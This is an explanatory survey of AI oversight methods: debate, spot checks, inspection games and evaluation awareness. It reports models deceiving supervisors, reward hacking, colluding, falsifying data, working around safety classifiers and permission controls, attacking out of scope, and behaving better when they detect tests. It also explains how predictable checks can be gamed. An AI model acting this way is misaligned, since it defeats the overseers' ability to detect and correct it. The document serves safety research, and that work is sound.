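Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the runs without a conflicting goal. They compared students trained on weak labels with the same models trained on correct labels, and again found that only the student knew the answers to many of the lost questions. They could not tell whether the students were deceiving their supervisors or had learned from more wrong labels on those questions.

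Under either explanation, the supervisor can't see many of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues' confidence term wouldn't help against a strategic student, because it works by trusting the student over the label. Their plan for using weak-to-strong training assumes that pretrained models won't have long-term goals and so won't set out to deceive. They list this as an assumption to test.

Lang and colleagues' bound holds for any classifier that matches the labels well and gives similar inputs the same answer, however it was trained, so it offers some protection whatever the student's motives. A student that gave good answers only where the supervisor could check them would have to answer some similar questions differently, and a developer could look for this by comparing its answers to paraphrases. But if the supervisor can't check answers on a whole topic, it can't check the answers to paraphrases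 either, and the student can be consistently wrong about all of them.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training the student only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident in, did not lower the deception score. They suggest that the student may infer what the supervisor knows from the selection of examples. A simpler explanation is that the filter removes most training examples on questions the supervisor doesn't know, so little in the training data counteracts the competing goal on those questions.

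The second remedy was to have the weak model supervise a medium-sized one, which then supervised the strong one. This consistently lowered the score and also improved accuracy, though much of the problem remained. Yang and colleagues suggest that it helps because the medium-sized model knows some answers that the weak model doesn't. The remedy would provide no additional check on questions that only the strong model can judge.

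## Recursive questioning and debate

A person who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge small parts of it. Several proposals for supervising AI therefore have a model split a hard question into easier ones, then follow one chain of these down to a step a person can check. The person sees only a tiny part of the work, so the method works only if errors elsewhere can't stay hidden.

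### One wrong number among 8,000

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines asking an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The supervisor also asks about the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000. The answers for the two halves determine the answer for the whole, since two odd counts, for example, add up to an even one. If the three answers are consistent, the original answer earns a good reward. The supervisor then picks one half at random and splits it in the same way. After about 13 splits a single number is left, the AI states whether it is prime, and the supervisor checks this by hand.

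An AI that would pass every possible check must give only correct answers. Its answers for single numbers are right because those are checked by hand, its answers for pairs are right because they must agree with its answers for single numbers, and so on up to 8,000. Suppose instead that the AI makes one mistake and counts 1 as a prime.

| Range | Number of primes | Correct answer | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
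| 1 to 8,000 | 1,007 | Odd | Even |
| 1 to 4,000 | 550 | Even | Odd |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 457 | Odd | Odd |
| 1 to 2,000 | 303 | Odd | Even |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 247 | Odd | Odd |

The AI is wrong about every range that includes 1, but its answers are always consistent with each other. Only the check on the number 1 can expose the mistake. If the supervisor is equally likely to end up checking any number, the chance of missing the mistake is 7,999/8,000, and asking again produces the same wrong answer. Even if the AI is undecided about whether 1 is prime, Christiano calculates that it will make about 8,000 errors on average before it learns.

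Random errors are much easier to catch. An AI that guessed every answer would fail each comparison half the time, so it would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all 13.

### Why plan for adversarial errors?

Nobody placed the mistake about the number 1 on purpose. As described earlier, Christiano wants supervision to withstand such errors anyway, because theory can't predict when they will come. He sees three possible responses:

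- Give up supervised learning, which would mean losing a very effective method.
- Understand supervised learning well enough to control its errors. This may be impossible, because the statements that researchers would want to prove may not be true.
- Build systems that tolerate a small number of errors wherever they fall, which he considers by far the least demanding option.

He also treats this kind of failure as a useful warning. In the primes example, the supervisor almost never checks the case that decides the answer. This is a weakness in the training data, whatever caused the AI's mistake. A proof that covers adversarial errors rules out this weakness and similar ones that nobody has thought of.

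Any limit on the number of mistakes depends on continued feedback. If developers train a system for a month and then release it with no further updates, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. When feedback is sparse, the system can also make many bad decisions for each mistake the theory counts.

### Two cases with a real adversary

Christiano describes two situations in which errors could come at the worst time. He calls both outlandish, but does not know whether the problem is limited to such cases.

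In the first, aliens breed humans to solve challenges, allowing them one child for each challenge solved. These humans would come to care about many things besides challenges. If they discovered what was going on, they might deliberately give a bad answer to achieve another goal, such as escape. Machine learning also involves trying many candidate models and keeping those that perform well. One of these models might perform well only because it recognises that it must do so to survive, and might behave differently once its survival no longer depends on its answers.

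The second case is an AI that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. One hypothesis is that the world is a computer simulation that will soon stop. Until the supposed end, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary view, so no evidence counts against it. An AI that took this hypothesis seriously might behave very strangely when it expected the end to be near.

A system that tolerates a limited number of adversarial errors could survive both cases. If the AI initially considers the simulation hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the ordinary view, and each failed prediction cuts those odds to a tenth, then after three failures it considers the two equally likely. Similarly, every time a model misbehaves, an honest competitor gains on it, as long as selection continues. Tolerating a limited number of errors isn't enough if the AI is almost certain that it is in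 a simulation, or if the search never found an honest model. Christiano regards those as failures of the learning algorithm itself, which better algorithms would have to prevent.

### Letting an opponent choose the branch

Christiano concludes that supervisors need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising. In debate, which he proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018, a second AI does this by arguing against the first before a human judge. In the primes example, an opponent that knows the primes would always choose the half that contains the mistake and would reach the number 1 after about 13 choices. A supervisor choosing at random would need about 8,000 attempts on average.

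Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the 2018 proposal proved debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The result also holds for computations that consult an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. This matters for AI safety because researchers model human judgment as an oracle. A similar theorem holds for a single AI with no opponent, but only for computations that don't use an oracle.

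*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts a debate protocol as valid only if the honest debater can force the correct outcome whatever the dishonest one does. This worst-case guarantee covers only the debaters' behaviour. Chen and colleagues say it assumes that the debaters have equal abilities, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them tells the truth. The last assumption depends on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

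A dishonest debater may present a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses such obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the flaw. The method requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, and it still treats human judgment as an oracle.

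*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds two assumptions. The system must work in a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake does great harm. Training must also explore enough strategies, because it could miss the intended result if debaters never try certain highly rewarded ones.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents the judge as a function that gives a fixed answer of 0 or 1 to every question. The correct outcome of a debate is whatever the full computation would produce from those answers, so the theorem has no separate notion of judge error. For example, if the judge believes that 1 is a prime, the "correct" answer to whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even is "even", although the true count is odd.

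Debate can make such a mistake more harmful, because an opponent who helps the judge find the AI's errors can also exploit the judge's own. A supervisor who picks branches at random reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, but a debater defending "even" can lead the judge there every time.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving starts from a computation that would consult people at many points. It is too large to run in full, and debate is a way to skip most of it. Asking more questions can average out random errors, but to avoid systematic errors the computation has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement, so he looks for ways to add protection against systematic errors to a computation that lacks it.

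### Overwriting some of the judge's answers

Irving's protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to falsify it. Bob also chooses a set of questions with total probability at most ε under some distribution μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, he can replace the human's answer with any other.

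Bob can use this power to correct human mistakes that Alice is exploiting. He can also replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice needs an argument that tolerates some errors. Irving states that if neither debater has computational limits, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε share of errors.

In the primes example, suppose ε is 1% and μ is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 8,000. Bob can then overwrite 80 answers, and the judge may also be wrong about 80 numbers.

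| Alice's statement about the number of primes | True? | Judge's mistakes | Count from the judge's answers | Lowest count Bob can produce | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,050 | No | Accepts 80 non-primes | 1,087 | 1,007 | Loses |
| More than 950 | Yes | Accepts 80 non-primes | 1,087 | 1,007 | Wins |
| More than 900 | Yes | Rejects 80 primes | 927 | 847 | Loses |
| More than 840 | Yes | Rejects 80 primes | 927 | 847 | Wins |

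In the first row, the judge's mistakes would have let Alice win with a false statement, but Bob corrects them. In the third row, Alice loses although her statement is true, because the judge's 80 mistakes and Bob's 80 changes add up. So a loss for Alice doesn't show that her statement is false. To be certain of winning with a true statement, she needs a margin of 160. She can never win with the statement that the number of primes is odd, because Bob needs to change only one answer.

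The equilibrium is less clear for debaters with limited computing power, who can consider only sets of errors that have an efficient description. Irving suspects that something useful still holds for them, but isn't confident.

A practical difficulty is that Bob's set is far too large to write down. If questions are 100 bits long, he would have to mark each of 2^100 questions as accepted or rejected. Irving solves this with a technique from earlier debate protocols called cross-examination:

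1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob in its current state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
3. The protocol draws a sample of questions from μ and asks Cliff which ones it would reject, to confirm that the share is at most ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob can set the answer.

Cliff returns to its saved state after every question, so its choices can't adapt to the debate. However, it has to plan its rejections before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same human question, and he does not know how to divide the rejection budget between them.

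### Ordinary questions and debated questions

The protocol does not specify whether μ is the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. A low error rate on natural questions gives no protection if debaters steer towards questions the judge is likely to get wrong. A low error rate on the induced distribution would protect the judge directly, and developers can observe that distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But the induced questions may be very strange, nothing ensures that people answer them well, and they can change whenever the debaters receive more training.

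A protocol could instead return "uncertain" whenever the debated questions differ too much from ordinary ones. This would avoid some wrong verdicts but leave some questions unanswered, perhaps including those for which people most need help from AI.

### Wei Dai's objections

The size of μ's domain also matters. If the domain is the numbers up to one million, Bob can overwrite 1% of the answers, which is 10,000. That is enough to overwrite all 8,000 answers in the debate about primes, so Alice can't use human answers to prove anything in that debate.

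Wei Dai made this point with a different example, which replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any given program halts. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program halts, and μ is uniform over all programs. If Alice can't settle this alone, she needs the oracle. But the programs relevant to the question are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject every answer that would help her. The example assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question. Wei Dai was not sure how relevant the analogy was.

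In the cross-examination version he does, because the protocol copies Bob after the debaters receive the question. A guarantee that holds for every question and every location of the errors has to allow for this, since all the errors might concern the question under debate. A guarantee for most questions could be less pessimistic. Suppose a judge's 10,000 mistakes about the first million numbers are fixed in advance, like the choices of an oblivious adversary in learning theory. If the million numbers are divided into 125 blocks of 8,000, the mistakes can completely cover at most one block.

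Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no trusted answers. Irving responded with the two suggestions described earlier, but he did not reply to the halting example. He acknowledged that checking people's answers against those of more expert teams requires knowing μ, which is hard, and that tuning ε to what is practical isn't ideal.

Extra effort may also leave the most important errors in place. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. On average, the research increased the probability they gave to the correct answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, the research made them more confident in the wrong answer. Many took a failure to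 find contradicting evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was right. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. A more careful answer can therefore share the errors of the quick one, and comparing the two would make ε look too small.

### Measuring errors within one computation

Chen and colleagues count only errors in the oracle answers that a computation uses. They call the computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers are changed. Errors on millions of unrelated questions then no longer matter, which avoids the problem in Wei Dai's example.

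For robust computations, they also show how to do without the second debater. In one of their protocols, a single AI commits to the full list of questions and answers in the computation, using a cryptographic method that prevents later changes. The verifier then checks a random sample against the oracle. If the AI has falsified fewer than ε of the answers, the output is still right. If it has falsified more, the sample will probably reveal it. With ε at 1%, for example, 300 random checks find at least one false answer with about 95% probability. The number of checks depends on ε and doesn't grow with the size of the computation.

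This method can't work for the parity of the primes, because the output depends on every answer being right, so the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol can efficiently verify all computations that use an oracle.

Developers must also now know that people are wrong on less than 1% of the questions in this computation, whereas Irving's assumption concerns a much larger set of questions. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though both methods can fail when people share a misconception.

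### When the argument changes the answer

In Irving's protocol, a person's chance of error depends on the question. The commenter Roger Dearnaley objected that this chance also depends on whether the person is tired, rushed or being manipulated. He expects tiredness to produce mostly random errors and manipulation to produce errors in a particular direction.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested manipulation in debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style in its later speeches, by repeating an early framing of the case (anchoring), using logical fallacies, adding empty jargon or speaking at greater length. The other side's speeches were unchanged from an ordinary debate. Each of 369 participants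 judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

The manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. It helped whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

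The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and changed none in the other. The result therefore reflects some selection for arguments that work, though much less than training would provide. Only one side used manipulation in each debate. Trained debaters could both learn it, and the effects might then partly cancel. The study also didn't test whether debaters would discover these styles without instructions. Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

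People can learn from debates despite such biases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy didn't improve. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

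These are average results for statements that the researchers wrote in advance. Debaters in Irving's protocol would look for the questions on which the judge does worst. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this difference and cite Voudouris and colleagues' argument that what matters is the worst case among the claims a dishonest debater can reach. Even on average, people were wrong about 42% of the time after the debate. That figure covers whole debates, so it isn't an estimate of ε, which concerns the small final questions.

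Judges may be less accurate on harder questions for two reasons, which *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. They may find hard debates more difficult without favouring either side, or false claims may become as easy to defend as true ones. In the first case, training still rewards honesty on average, but the signal is weaker. In the second, training no longer favours honesty. Verdicts alone can't always show which explanation is right, so the paper provides flawed solutions in which experts have marked the actual errors. Researchers can use these to test whether a judge rejected a solution because of its real flaw or because of a misleading criticism.

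### Training a critic against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a judge with systematic errors. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, were the same Gemini model with different instructions. Alice solved competition maths problems, Bob criticised her solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the average of those votes. Averaging reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

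| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because developers with no answer key can't tell when the peak occurs and so need training that doesn't collapse afterwards. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained close to its peak. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting Alice reply to the criticism made up for this.

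These results depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The researchers cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which training improved the solutions, but the critic also learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

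In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They tolerate a dishonest Bob because developers discard his criticisms after training and keep only Alice's first answer. Bob also speaks second, so he can adapt to what Alice wrote. This advantage makes the test stricter for Alice, but the judge may miss subtle flaws if Bob wins by other means.

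Brown-Cohen and Kenton also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers plan to start with models that don't yet collude and to train them in a way that discourages it. Irving's protocol needs similar effort from Bob, since his right to overwrite the judge's mistakes has no effect if he chooses not to use it.

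## Estimating failures from spot checks

In a spot check, an inspector examines a random sample of a model's outputs and infers how many of the rest are bad. Unlike a debate, which leads the judge to one disputed step, a spot check needs no opponent.

### What 300 clean outputs show

Suppose a model has written 10,000 outputs. An inspector picks 300 at random, examines them and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the outputs were failures, each pick would have a 99% chance of landing on a good one, so the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be about

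0.99^300 = 4.9%.

The exact figure is 4.7%, because the inspector never picks the same output twice. The chance is lower if the batch contains more than 100 failures. The inspector can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the outputs are failures. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a batch with at least 1% failures less than 5% of the time.

For n clean checks, the same reasoning puts the failure rate below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that such a trial doesn't rule out the side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the trial's methods for detecting harm were.

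Every set of 300 outputs is equally likely to be the sample, so the probability that it misses all 100 failures is 4.7%, whether they are scattered by chance or placed by an adversary. Guarantees about random error require the mistakes themselves to be random, but this one relies only on the inspector's random sampling. The bound therefore holds against strategic error if the inspector draws the sample unpredictably after the outputs are fixed and recognises every failure in it.

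Election auditors state this guarantee formally. A risk-limiting audit compares a sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) models an adversary who labels the ballots, groups them into batches and reports the counts, and who cannot change these choices afterward. The limit must hold for every set of ballots and every permitted adversary, with probabilities that come only from the auditor's random choices.

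### Predictable checks

If reviewers always read the first 300 outputs, a model that knows this can make the other 9,700 bad and still pass. Partial knowledge also weakens the bound. If reviewers never pick outputs longer than ten pages, and 4,000 outputs are that long, the bound covers only the remaining 6,000.

To prevent this, Colorado rolls a ten-sided die 20 times in a public ceremony, as *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes. A program turns the result into a list of ballots to examine. There are 10^20 possible results, too many for anyone to prepare for. Anyone can recompute the list afterwards, but only observers at the audit can confirm that officials examined the ballots on it.

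The sample should be random and drawn only after the results it will check have been recorded. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) requires officials to publish the results and the individual vote records before they draw the sample. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends waiting until the count has processed a batch, because malicious software that knew the sample could misrecord only the ballots outside it. It also assumes that the paper ballots are physically secure. For an AI system, the equivalent is a record of outputs that the model can't alter.

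Inspectors may also want to examine anything that looks suspicious. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* allows these extra checks but excludes them from the random sample unless the random draw also picks those ballots. A developer who reads 200 suspicious outputs and 100 random ones can therefore count only the 100 random ones in the rule of three, which gives a bound of 3%.

### Failures that the checker misses

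Suppose the checker has only a 50% chance of noticing each failure. If 2% of outputs are failures, the checker will then notice failures in about 1% of the outputs it checks, so 300 checks that find no failures put the true rate below 2% instead of 1%. If a second, independent check of each output raises the chance of noticing a failure to 75%, the bound falls to about 1.3%.

This correction works only if the checker's misses are random. Suppose the checker never notices invented quotations from out-of-print books. The 300 clean outputs still limit the rate of all other kinds of failure to about 1%, but every output in the batch could contain such a quotation, and repeating the same check would find none of them.

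Inspectors can measure how much a checker misses by planting known failures in the sample. If the checker finds half of them, the 2% bound is correct only when real failures are as easy to notice as the planted ones. Training can make real failures harder to notice, as it did with the verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word.

### When one output can do all the harm

A failure rate below 1% still allows up to about 100 failures among 10,000 outputs. That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but a single output that deletes a company's records could outweigh all the others. The chance that a spot check catches at least one failure depends on how many there are.

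| Failures among 10,000 outputs | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single failure, the inspector would have to check 9,500 outputs.

Some failure rates in current models are this low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of missing all 17. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, 300 random checks would find no cases at least 97% of the time.

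### Feedback on one decision in a hundred

Checks can also correct a system that is still learning. In Christiano's example from *Handling adversarial errors*, a random 1% of decisions get feedback, so the learner makes 99 bad decisions on average before one is corrected.

The number of uncorrected bad decisions can be much larger than the average. The chance that the first 300 all go unchecked is 0.99^300, the same 4.9% as before. Checking 10% of decisions would reduce the average from 99 to 9. Christiano sees this as the biggest reason to check a substantial share of decisions.

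His calculation counts decisions without weighting them by the harm they do. A hundred slightly worse restaurant recommendations may be acceptable if they help teach a system something. But if one of a hundred decisions does irreversible harm, feedback can prevent a repetition but can't undo the harm, even if the supervisor checks that decision.

### Why inspectors randomise

Inspection can also deter violations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may break a rule and hide it. This work began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The inspector's problem resembles ordinary statistical testing, except that the inspectee can manipulate the data.

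*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a simple case, ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay, and the company could save money by stopping the checks. If it stopped, passengers would have no reason to pay, and checks would become worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random.

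Let f be the fare, b the fine and p the chance of a check. A passenger without a ticket pays pb on average, so fare dodging is unprofitable if

p > f/b.

If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, the company has to check more than 5% of passengers to make fare evasion unprofitable. In equilibrium it checks exactly 5%, and the share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of one check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.50, that share is 2.5%.

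Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly matched the recommended check rate. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began. These dodgers were therefore less likely to be checked, even though the overall check rate was high enough.

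### The check rate that makes a violation unprofitable

In the arms control version, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. If P is the probability of detection, the violation has an expected value of (1 − P)d − Pb, which is negative when

P > d/(b + d).

If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector must detect more than half of all violations. If the penalty is nine times the gain, detecting 10% is enough. If only one of 10,000 outputs is bad, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it, so the penalty has to be more than 32 times the gain.

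Inspectors should check outputs more often where a violation would gain more. Suppose 9,900 outputs are routine and 100 are sensitive, such as changes to a security system. A violation that goes undetected gains 1 unit in a routine output and 50 in a sensitive one, and a violation that is caught loses 100 in either. To reduce the expected gain to zero, the inspector must check 1/101, or about 1%, of routine outputs and 50/150, or about 33%, of sensitive ones, which takes about 130 checks in all. If the inspector instead spread 300 checks evenly, a violation in a sensitive output would still gain 45.5 units on average.

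A check rate that deters violations may still be too low to estimate the failure rate precisely. In this example, the inspector examines about 100 routine outputs. Even if all of them are clean, the failure rate among routine outputs could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

An inspectee who can watch the inspector has a further advantage. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if the inspection is still unused, and in the third if it has not been used by then. The inspectee still expects to gain half the value of a successful violation, because it can violate safely once it has seen the inspection. If the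 inspectee could not see inspections, the inspector could pick one of the three periods at random and reduce the expected gain to a third of that value.

In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on whether undetected violations have already happened. Inspectors can therefore use the plan in practice, since they usually don't know whether any have.

Inspectors can do better by committing to a plan in advance. In the ticket game, some passengers always travel without paying because the company would stop checking if everyone paid. An inspector can prevent this by credibly announcing the check rate and keeping to it even when nobody breaks the rules. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspector should announce only the rate, because an inspectee who knew which cases would be checked could break the rules in the others. In von Stengel's model, commitment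 makes the inspectee obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

### What deterrence assumes

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, assuming that any violation would be strategic. For this to work, the inspectee has to know roughly how likely detection is, compare the possible gain with the penalty, and be able to choose whether to comply. A passenger who has left a monthly ticket at home meets none of these conditions when boarding, so a higher fine won't make them pay.

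It is uncertain whether an AI model meets the conditions for deterrence. Its developer can retrain it or withdraw it from use, but these are penalties only if the model's goals give it a reason to avoid them. Deterrence also fails if detection is not certain and the gain from a violation is large enough. If one successful violation would put the model permanently beyond its developer's control, the gain could exceed any penalty the developer can impose.

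During reinforcement learning, the same formula can apply even if the model doesn't anticipate punishment. Suppose a violation earns a reward of d when unchecked and −b when checked. Its average reward is negative if the check rate exceeds d/(b + d), so training makes it less common. This requires training to continue and checked cases to look like unchecked ones. If the model can tell them apart, training can teach it to follow the rule only when a check is likely.

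### How often models recognise tests

Before releasing a model, developers test it in situations they have designed. If the model can tell these tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, 300 clean tests limit its failure rate only in tests. If it recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 150 can reveal failures, so the bound on its failure rate in real use doubles from 1% to 2%, provided that those 150 resemble real use. If it recognises every test, the tests put no bound on its failure rate in real use.

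Developers measure a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, such as searching its written reasoning for remarks about it and looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity. The figures for Claude below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by the LessWrong user cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

| Model | Setting and measure | Rate |
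|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort, written remarks | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort, written remarks | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated audits, internal signs linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The two measures aren't comparable, but both are higher for the newest model. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment. Anthropic had reached a similar view in October 2025, when it chose not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that they were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

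Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that internal evaluation awareness rose with size along a power law.

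Written remarks can miss much of this awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks in most of the open-weight models it studied. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and in all six the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. They scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The information is therefore present inside the models, but that doesn't prove the models use it.

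### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning to change its awareness of being tested. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. The effect was statistically clear but incomplete, perhaps because the model can remain aware of the test after the visible remarks are gone.

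In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Finding no cheating with the sentence included would therefore have been poor evidence about how Fable 5.2 behaves without it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

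Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misidentified what the test was about. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

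The UK AI Security Institute had a related problem with GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the tests exaggerate the danger. However, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

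These results make it hard to adjust test scores to account for awareness. Cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a developer can't tell whether the true failure rate is higher or lower than the test rate.

One alternative is to make tests out of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model remarked on being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so the awareness that models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. But Astra made such remarks in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, while the mixture of models that did the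 original work made them in 0.76%.

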